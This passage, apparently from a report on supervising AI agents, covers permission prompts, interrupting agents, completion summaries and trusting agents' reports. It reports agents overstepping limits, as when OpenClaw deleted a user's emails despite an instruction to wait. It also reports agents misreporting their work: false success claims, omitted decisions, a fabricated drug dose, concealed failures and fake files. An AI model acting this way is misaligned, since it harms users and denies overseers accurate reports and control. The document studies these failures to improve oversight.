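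Needless prompts also make the useful ones less valuable. Suppose a developer answers 50 prompts about harmless commands before reaching 50 that carry the usual risk. The harmless ones cost her $8.33 in time. If they also reduce her detection rate from 17 to 5 per cent, each later prompt prevents 12 cents less in losses, which adds $6 to the cost. The $6 is an upper limit, because answering the useful prompts would tire her too.

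In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the same effect with 125 actions by coding agents. An automated guard estimated the risk of each action and sent some to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in its first 25 reviews. Its catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when the guard sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions.

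Turan emphasizes that this follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from measurements of real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks especially doubtful, given that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. If people do badly even when fresh, prompts have to be easier to judge as well as fewer.

### Can a better prompt restore attention?

People also get used to security warnings and stop reading them, an effect called habituation. Hossain and colleagues summarize the older research. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser security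 warnings depended strongly on their design.

Encouragingly, the research on browsers shows that people don't ignore every warning. But a browser usually shows a security warning because it has detected a possible problem, whereas an agent may ask for permission before any ordinary command. Users who repeatedly see prompts about harmless actions learn that approving them is nearly always right, so they probably get used to permission prompts faster than to browser warnings.

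Hossain and colleagues tried to make approval prompts easier to judge. Their prompt repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and explains how it relates to earlier steps. In the invoice example, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the supporting records, which come from a separate monitor rather than the agent's own account.

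Participants approved 24.2 per cent of the harmful requests with this prompt, compared with 55.0 per cent with the conventional one. The median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. Much of the improvement came from the additional information itself. Another group saw the same facts as a chronological list of events and approved 32.5 per cent of the harmful requests, at 38.6 seconds per decision. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

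With the new prompt, participants also refused more of the legitimate requests, and they did no better than with the plain list when a violation depended on several linked steps. Users can't judge a consequence that the monitor fails to detect, and in a separate test the monitor caught 89.2 per cent of violations. Each person made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether the design prevents habituation.

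At $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 28 cents. If the same improvement in detection applied to the developer's commands, it would prevent another 31 cents of loss per command, and the additional false alarms could easily cancel the 3-cent gain. If a dangerous command could cost $10,000, the longer prompt would prevent another $3.08 of loss per command for the same 28 cents.

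## Can a user watch and interrupt an agent while it works?

A permission prompt makes the agent wait for approval, but people approve many dangerous actions. The user can instead let the agent work and step in only when something goes wrong. This saves her from answering prompts, but she has to notice the problem herself.

### Controls for a running agent

A user can follow an agent's work in a live view of its browser or terminal and on a progress list that marks off completed steps. If she leaves, she gets a notification when the agent finishes or needs an answer. She can also pause the agent, redirect it with a new message, take over the browser or stop the task.

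Replit's software-building agent has controls that take effect at different times. Users can queue messages for the agent to read when it finishes its current turn, which is the work it does before handing control back to the user. "Steer now" moves a queued message into the current turn, and "Stop" interrupts the work.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes four ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is busy. Suppose the Lisbon traveller writes "Don't book the hotel" while the agent is paying for the flight:

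| Setting | What happens to the message | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The model reads it after the current batch of actions | The agent pays for the flight but skips the hotel |
| Followup | It waits until the whole task ends | The agent has already booked the hotel |
| Collect | It waits until the task ends, then joins other waiting messages | The agent has already booked the hotel |
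| Interrupt | The software aborts the task and starts on the new message | The agent may stop in the middle of the payment |

### What an interruption needs to succeed

An interruption prevents harm only if the user is looking, understands what she sees and reacts before the action takes effect, and if the agent then halts in a safe state. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

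P(harm prevented) = P(looking) × P(understands) × P(reacts in time) × P(halts safely)

Suppose the traveller is looking at the screen half the time and recognizes a wrong date in 60 per cent of the cases she sees. She reacts before the payment in half of those, and the agent then halts safely 80 per cent of the time. She prevents only 12 per cent of the wrong payments, although none of the four figures is especially low. A permission prompt holds the payment until she responds, so she doesn't have to be looking at the right moment or react quickly, but she still has to recognize the wrong date.

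Users have the hardest time stopping an agent when one quick action does all the damage. An agent booking a trip may click "pay" seconds after filling in the form, before the traveller has read the date. Interrupting works better when the harm builds up gradually. If an agent is spending half an hour on the wrong approach, stopping it partway still saves the remaining time.

An agent is in a safe state when stopping it doesn't create a new problem. If the agent stops after paying for the flight but before booking the hotel, the traveller has a non-refundable ticket and no hotel room. If it stops during the payment, she may not know whether the payment went through, and has to check with the airline before trying again.

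### How Claude Code users supervise their agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code records to study how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

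Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correction. Experienced users may also have learned to recognize when to step in.

Another explanation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that experienced users set harder tasks. The same study found that users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, so interruptions could rise with experience even if experienced users watched no more carefully than beginners. Comparing the two groups on equally complex tasks would help separate the explanations.

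Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from the product's design, because Claude Code required approval by default at the time and users who wanted fewer prompts first had to find the setting for that. The most experienced users were also unusually active: the study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

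Interruption rates don't show how many errors users caught. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
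| The requirements had changed | 5% |

If these shares also apply to experienced users, they interrupted about 3 per cent of turns to supply context or corrections. Nobody knows how many of the other turns contained errors that users missed, so the study gives no detection rate. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's classifications.

Users could have made many of the interruptions for slowness without watching closely. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't read the agent's reasoning as it worked, but they did notice when a run took unusually long. The higher interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that experienced users follow the agent's work closely.

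Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops, asked about vague or incomplete requests in 13 per cent, asked for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent and asked for approval in 11 per cent. These pauses don't require the user to be watching, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

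The study describes users who had chosen to stop approving each step. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so many beginners have to supervise agents without the practice those users had.

### How much attention does a long task need?

Most turns in Anthropic's study were too short for watching to matter much. The median was about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Forty-five minutes is longer than the half-hour that Bainbridge thought a person could watch a display on which little happens.

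Long tasks still often need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, examined tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The estimate is of human working time, so the agents may have worked for much less or more than four hours.

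The figure doesn't show how closely the researchers had to watch. One short message counts the same as ten corrections, and some interventions may have added a new requirement instead of fixing an error. A model judged whether each task had succeeded. Still, someone who delegates a task of this size should probably expect to step in at least once.

If booking the Lisbon trip takes 20 minutes and the traveller's time is worth €30 an hour, watching the whole task to be ready for that moment costs her €10. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that costs €870, catching every mistake would save her €17.40 on average, for a net gain of €7.40. The one-minute check before payment catches only half the mistakes but has a net gain of €8.20. She would do better to leave and let the agent notify her at scheduled confirmation points, as Zhou and colleagues propose.

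### What do people notice when they watch?

A user who watches everything an agent does can still miss something important. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues studied people supervising an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they may not want. A common example is a pre-ticked box that gives permission to share personal data.

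The researchers built 16 websites that resembled online shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. They first tested six agents without supervision. Some agents detected a problem but continued. Claude 3.7, for example, identified a duplicate item in the shopping basket and still went to the checkout. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user on the other five tasks.

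Twenty-two people then did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings that showed the agent's written plan beside its browser. They could pause the video, approve what the agent was doing by letting the video continue, or skip the task if they disagreed. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about dark patterns.

Participants avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising, averaged over the 16 patterns. They avoided it more often when supervising on ten patterns, equally often on four and less often on two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by about nine percentage points.

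The five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask are the best test of the human supervisor, because Operator had avoided the manipulation in the others without help.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
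| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On average, people avoided these five manipulative patterns 54 per cent of the time when supervising, compared with 33 per cent when working alone.

Participants mostly stepped in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to accept its choices. They often ended the task without identifying the manipulation. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern, so the avoidance rate doesn't measure how often participants detected it. Ending a task also had no consequences for participants, whereas the Lisbon traveller would still need a flight.

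Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 per cent of the tasks they did alone. Their comments suggest a reason for this small difference. Tang and colleagues found that supervisors focused on what the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Similarly, a traveller who watches an agent select a flight may never look at the other flights.

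Following the display also took mental effort. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

Tang and colleagues suggest marking the live web page to show which parts the agent has read and which options it has considered, so the user doesn't have to follow two panels at once. They didn't test this design. Participants in their experiment watched a recording, so they didn't have to react in time. People supervising a live agent would have less time to think, though they might pay more attention if their own money were at stake.

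### An agent that didn't stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of them. Yue noticed the problem immediately but couldn't stop the agent in time. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, then had to run to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes.

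Willison (2026) reproduced a screenshot she had posted of the conversation. In one command, the agent described a "nuclear option" of trashing every email from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

Yue said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarize the earlier conversation to make room, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox had never triggered a summary, so she had learned little from it about how OpenClaw would handle the real one.

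Her explanation is plausible but incomplete. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed one. The press coverage, including *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), relies on her account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cautiously describes the agent as having "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

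Her messages probably failed because they reached the agent as ordinary text. If OpenClaw handled messages at the time the way its later documentation describes, a message had to wait for the current batch of actions to finish, and the model then had to read it and follow it. A single command can move hundreds of emails to the trash before that happens.

Users could stop an OpenClaw run without relying on the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue the software recognized a plain "stop" as a command. Users had to know the exact wording, because a longer message might not match. Around the time of the incident, OpenClaw released a test version that also recognized "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", even with exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the timing suggests a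 connection.

Shutting down the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model understanding or obeying an instruction. A stop button should work the same way, and the user should be able to reach it from her phone if she instructs the agent from there. Even a button like that would have been too late for the emails the agent had already deleted. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her inbox, it could still have made its suggestions but couldn't have deleted anything.

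## What should an agent show the user when it has finished?

A user who wasn't watching, or who couldn't stop the agent in time, has to find out afterwards what it did. The Lisbon traveller may come back to a message that her trip is booked, followed by a trace of forty steps. Reading the whole trace could take longer than booking the trip herself, but a three-sentence summary may leave out the step where the agent took the dates from an old page.

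### How much a summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions across thousands of sessions recorded by real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. Messages left out only slightly more when the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code, so a thin summary is only a weak sign that the code will need fixing.

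Most of the actions missing from a summary don't matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a user would need to see to verify the answer. The average run had about twelve steps, of which only three contained such evidence. The rest were mostly loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A summary could therefore omit the other three-quarters of the steps without losing anything important. A language model that selected the relevant web pages automatically found 86 per cent of those the researchers had marked.

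### Forms of summary

Products and research prototypes present finished work in several ways:

| Form | What it shows well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | The outcome, in a few sentences | Sources, failed searches and choices |
| Step list with screenshots | What happened at each step | The one important step among dozens of routine ones |
| Flowchart | Missing or misdirected steps | A wrong fact inside a sensible step |
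| Cited answer | Where each fact came from | Sources the agent didn't consult |
| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the result fits the request, and what the agent took for granted | Actions nobody requested |
| Code diff with test results | The exact changes to the files | Effects outside the files, and requirements that no test covers |
| Recording | What the agent did on screen | Anything off screen, and the important moment in a long video |

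Many products combine these forms. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, the agent writes a plan and a task list before coding, shows diffs as it works and finishes with a "walkthrough", according to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*. According to another Google guide, the walkthrough covers the completed features, the technology used, the results of the agent's checks and instructions for the user. The agent can also provide screenshots and browser recordings, which Google recommends reviewing instead of scrolling through a raw log.

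OpenAI's Codex has a review pane that shows code changes. OpenAI's *Review* explains that the pane reflects the state of the whole project, so it includes the user's own edits, but she can narrow the view to the agent's last turn. The pane works only for projects that use Git, the standard version control system. It wouldn't show that the agent had also sent an email.

Chatbots commonly cite their sources, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a link to an agent's source often opens the page without the settings the agent used. If the agent sorted hotels by price and filtered them by district, the traveller has to repeat both steps to check that it chose the cheapest.

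### Three studies of summaries

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, whose trace lists the agent's steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology firm.

In the first study, people used the agent as it was, and most attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Five of the ten attempts to collect tuna recipes also failed, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the list of appetizers. Nine participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

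The researchers then designed three shorter summaries, each with annotated screenshots:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions and their order.
- The cited answer explained the result in a paragraph, with links to the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below that, it listed assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

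In the second study, participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full trace. They saw two wrong answers and one correct answer with each design.

| | Flowchart | Cited answer | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
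| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on correct answers | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |

Participants did best with the specification but took the longest with it on wrong answers. Some found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they consulted the full trace more often than with the other designs. By these figures, the specification is a better choice than the flowchart when accepting a wrong answer would cost more than about €53, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong and the user's time is worth €30 an hour.

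That calculation is only a rough guide. The detection rates come from 9, 12 and 15 successes in 23 attempts. Each design came with different questions, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. Participants also explained their reasoning aloud, which made the checks slower than they would be at home.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found enough information. Twelve new participants each judged answers to the same eight questions, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

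| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g, an effect size, measures how large a difference is compared with the usual variation between results. For the time saved, the 41-second difference divided by the typical spread of the times, about 62 seconds, gives 0.67. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

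A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three intervals are wide because the study was small. The new interface might have made people's judgements much more accurate or somewhat less accurate, and the time saving could be due to chance. The interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. One person could also contribute several judgements to the same average, so the intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow.

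The small rise in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54 per cent, with each interface. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. A user of the new interface would therefore check answers faster but miss just as many errors, and she would feel more confident in the wrong answers she accepted.

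The researchers added the ticks and highlights by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A product would need a model to produce the annotations, and that model would make mistakes of its own. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

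Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, which reopens the web pages the agent relied on, restores the filters it used and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and trace. Participants who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

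Unlike the ticks, HANSEL's evidence came from an automatic system, so the time saving doesn't depend on a researcher preparing each summary. But some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study often accepted a wrong answer because they would have followed a similar process themselves. A general description of the process, like a plan, doesn't show whether the agent used this year's conference dates or last year's.

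Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95 per cent of the right cases and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable process should then be 81 per cent sure that the answer is right, barely more than before she looked. Suppose she instead checks the dates in the answer against her calendar, and they match in 95 per cent of the right cases but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A match should make her 95 per cent sure that the answer is right.

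Evidence can be persuasive for the same reason. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing support for every criterion that came to mind, but that support didn't cover a criterion nobody had thought of. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. For example, a traveller could confirm that €470 and €400 were added correctly without noticing that the dates were wrong.

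Showing the agent's process helps users find errors in the process itself, especially when the process is unusual. Several participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken, such as reading a review to see whether its writer had children.

### When a flowchart helps

This may explain why a flowchart did much better in another study. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a flowchart of its steps. The user can see each step's inputs and outputs and run the step again. Twenty people reviewed office tasks such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. They recognized that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions (65 per cent) with the flowchart, compared with 7 of 23 (30 per cent) with only the chat, a progress list and the output.

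The graph helped most when the error changed its shape. In one task, the agent should have written books to three sheets but used only two, and participants could see that a branch was missing. In another, it sent two groups of articles to the wrong places. Five of six people noticed this with the graph, compared with one of six without it. The graph was less useful when the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. Three of six people caught that error with the graph and two of six without it. The outdated conference page wouldn't change the graph's shape either, because the graph of the Lisbon trip would look the same with the right dates.

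Every task in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the graph would lead people to reject correct work. Wu and colleagues also compared their graph with a baseline that showed much less information than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave their participants, who could always open the full trace. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) similarly reports that a structured view of a coding agent's trace helped people locate errors faster and more accurately than the raw terminal log.

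How people used the information also mattered. Those who compared different sources, such as the original instructions and the output, recognized the failure in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the output. One person in the output-only group concluded that the CV screening had worked because there were three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the difference doesn't prove that prompting everyone to do so would help as much.

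### What the agent didn't find or try

An agent's error can be something it failed to do, which a trace of its actions may not reveal. A traveller can confirm her hotel's price by opening its page, but to confirm that it was the cheapest suitable hotel, she needs to know which others the agent considered. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies complained that with citations, users "can only validate by the path they go through". Another participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

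Participants also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and failed to find it. One ranked the specification highest because it showed these gaps, while the flowchart and the cited answer made the result look more certain than it was. Users need to respond differently to a missing fact than to a contradicted one. For example, if the agent couldn't find out whether a fare includes a suitcase, the traveller can ask the airline, but if the airline's page says it doesn't, she has to pay for one or travel without it.

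HANSEL makes some gaps visible without a separate list. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, an agent had to name the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum, and it answered from memory rather than from a web page. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for such an answer, which would warn the user to check it.

Stated assumptions serve a similar purpose because they remind the user of the alternatives. Several participants liked them for this reason, but a short list can be falsely reassuring, and two people worried that an answer with few or no stated assumptions had left some out. A list of requirements is also incomplete. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance every unwanted thing an agent might do, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart, and recommends a separate pass through the trace to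 look for such actions.

### Which design rules have evidence behind them?

| Design rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Link claims to the exact page or step behind them | Tested: probably saves time, but no clear gain in accuracy | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| List requirements and assumptions | Tested: best of three designs in one study, no gain in detection in another | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
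| Show multi-step work as a graph with steps the user can open | Tested: higher detection rate, but no data on false alarms | Wu and colleagues |
| Encourage the user to compare the result with the request | Suggested: people who compared sources did better | Wu and colleagues |
| Distinguish "not found" from "contradicted" | Suggested: part of a tested interface, but with no test of its own | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
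| Name the options and sources the agent didn't examine | Suggested by participants | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Report unrequested actions separately | Suggested by research on automated checking | *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* |
| Link each claimed result to the action that verified it | Suggested by a study of agents' reports | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |

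The tested rules help the user find the evidence faster, but the studies give little reason to think that this alone helps her notice more wrong facts. The suggested rules address that problem more directly by having the agent tell her what to doubt. A summary that followed all eight rules could be as long as the trace, so the order matters. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study proposed putting the most important assumptions first. For a booking, these are the assumptions that would cause the most trouble if wrong, especially if the user can still do something about them.

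### Two summaries of the Lisbon trip

Suppose the agent has booked the trip using last year's conference dates. A typical short summary might read:

> Your Lisbon trip is booked! I looked up the conference dates, compared flights and hotels, and chose the best options within your budget. The total was €870. I've emailed the itinerary to your colleague.

Although nothing in this summary is obviously false and the process sounds reasonable, it leaves out the dates, so the traveller can't notice that they are wrong. It also refers to "the best options" without mentioning that she has to be at the airport before dawn.

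A better summary would be:

> Your trip is booked for €870 (limit: €900). Please check the dates before Thursday.
>
> - **Dates:** I assumed the conference runs from 12 to 14 June, based only on a page on its website last updated 13 months ago. I didn't check your calendar.
> - **Hotel:** €400 for 11 to 14 June. You can cancel free of charge until Thursday at 6 p.m.
> - **Flight:** €470, non-refundable. It leaves at 5:40 a.m. on 11 June. The next flight cost €60 more, which would have exceeded your limit.
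> - **Email:** I sent the itinerary to Paulo Reis at his work address.
> - **Luggage:** I couldn't find out whether the fare includes a suitcase.
> - **Alternatives:** I didn't check trains or other booking sites.

Each line would link to its source page, with the agent's search settings restored. The summary would leave out unsuccessful searches and the order in which the agent worked, because neither would help the traveller decide what to do next. The summary would help only if the agent reported its sources and gaps accurately.

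The longer version takes perhaps 25 seconds more to read, and comparing the dates with her calendar takes another minute. At €30 an hour, that time costs her about 70 cents. She can no longer recover the €470 she paid for the flight, but she can still save the €400 for the hotel. Assuming a 2 per cent chance that the dates are wrong, the longer summary is worth her time if it makes her at least 9 percentage points more likely to catch the error. Before payment, when she could still save the full €870, about 4 points would be enough.

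## Can the agent's own report be trusted?

The longer Lisbon summary protects the traveller only if it is true. If the agent reports that it found the dates on the conference website when it guessed them, she will probably stop looking for the error.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

On the Lisbon trip, the report could be wrong in four ways:

- A step's label doesn't match the action. The trace lists "select 11 June", but the agent clicked on 12 June.
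- The agent claims success by mistake. It reports that it sent the itinerary, but the email is stuck in the outbox.
- The report leaves out a decision. The agent chose a hotel across the river because the central ones were full, and doesn't mention it.
- The agent claims something it had reason to know was false. The airline's site returned an error, and the agent reports a confirmed seat.

In Zhou and colleagues' formative study, the most frequent agent error was a step label that didn't match the action, such as "click July 4th" for a step that selected July 9th. The label probably describes what the model meant to click, so only the screenshot shows what happened. Participants often skimmed the labels when looking for an error, but this kind is hard to find from the labels alone.

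*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistaken claim of success. A developer's application couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist before the application needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after he complained. Its code threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the change it reported, but the change didn't solve the problem.

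*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's report omitted a decision. The agent had to choose the best settings for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It picked a version trained on extra data and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. The report didn't mention that eight of the 80 extra examples came from the data used to measure the improvement. This overlap makes the result unreliable.

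An agent can report something it had reason to know was false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was looking up a dose of the drug Xarelto. Its log read "Dose found: None", but it then gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation.

Users may be unable to tell whether a false report is a lie or a mistake, such as a model overlooking something in a long record. Most researchers therefore check whether the report conflicts with the record of what the agent did, and avoid judging intent.

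### How often are reports wrong in ordinary work?

Yang and colleagues took a random sample of sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the records of the preceding work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent), not counting claims that the records couldn't settle.

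Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, so their figures cover only problems that users noticed. Sixty-nine per cent of the claims overstated the success of the task. The others misreported something the agent had seen, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, which doesn't include the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's replies.

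The rate looks much lower in studies of pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review with a written description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7 per cent. The rate was 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot, 4.5 per cent for Cursor and below 1 per cent for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

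The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, some of them from the same 406 pull requests. The most common fault, at 45 per cent, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. Another 22 per cent left out significant changes. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the false claims may have described plans that the agent never carried out.

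Their automatic score missed about 45 per cent of the mismatches that human annotators found in a test sample, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. Correcting for both errors would raise the rate to roughly 2.4 per cent. A bigger reason for the gap is that the score measures only surface agreement, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files. It can't detect a correctly described fix that doesn't work, and overstated success was the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' study.

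*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally similar in meaning to their code changes. However, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) warns that such similarity scores may not capture factual correctness. For example, the description "Fixes the login error" would closely match a change to the login code even if users still couldn't log in afterwards.

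Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80 per cent of the others. They may have noticed the bad descriptions or just the unfinished code. The mismatched pull requests that were accepted took an average of 56 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for the others.

### What do agents report when something goes wrong?

Guo and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as requested, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The requests didn't encourage the agents to lie. The researchers tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier. One of these models, GPT-5, also judged whether each agent had told the user about the problem.

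| Problem | What counted as concealment | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | Answering without reporting this | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering without reporting this | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent has no tool to download a file | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
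| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 61% | 0–83% |

In the two download tasks, agents also wrote a fake file and passed it off as the real one in 22 and 45 per cent of cases. A fake file didn't count if the agent gave any hint that it was made up.

These rates apply when a task is impossible, so they don't show how often an agent deceives users in ordinary work. Many of the requests also demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed that demand for three of the models, concealment fell from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent.

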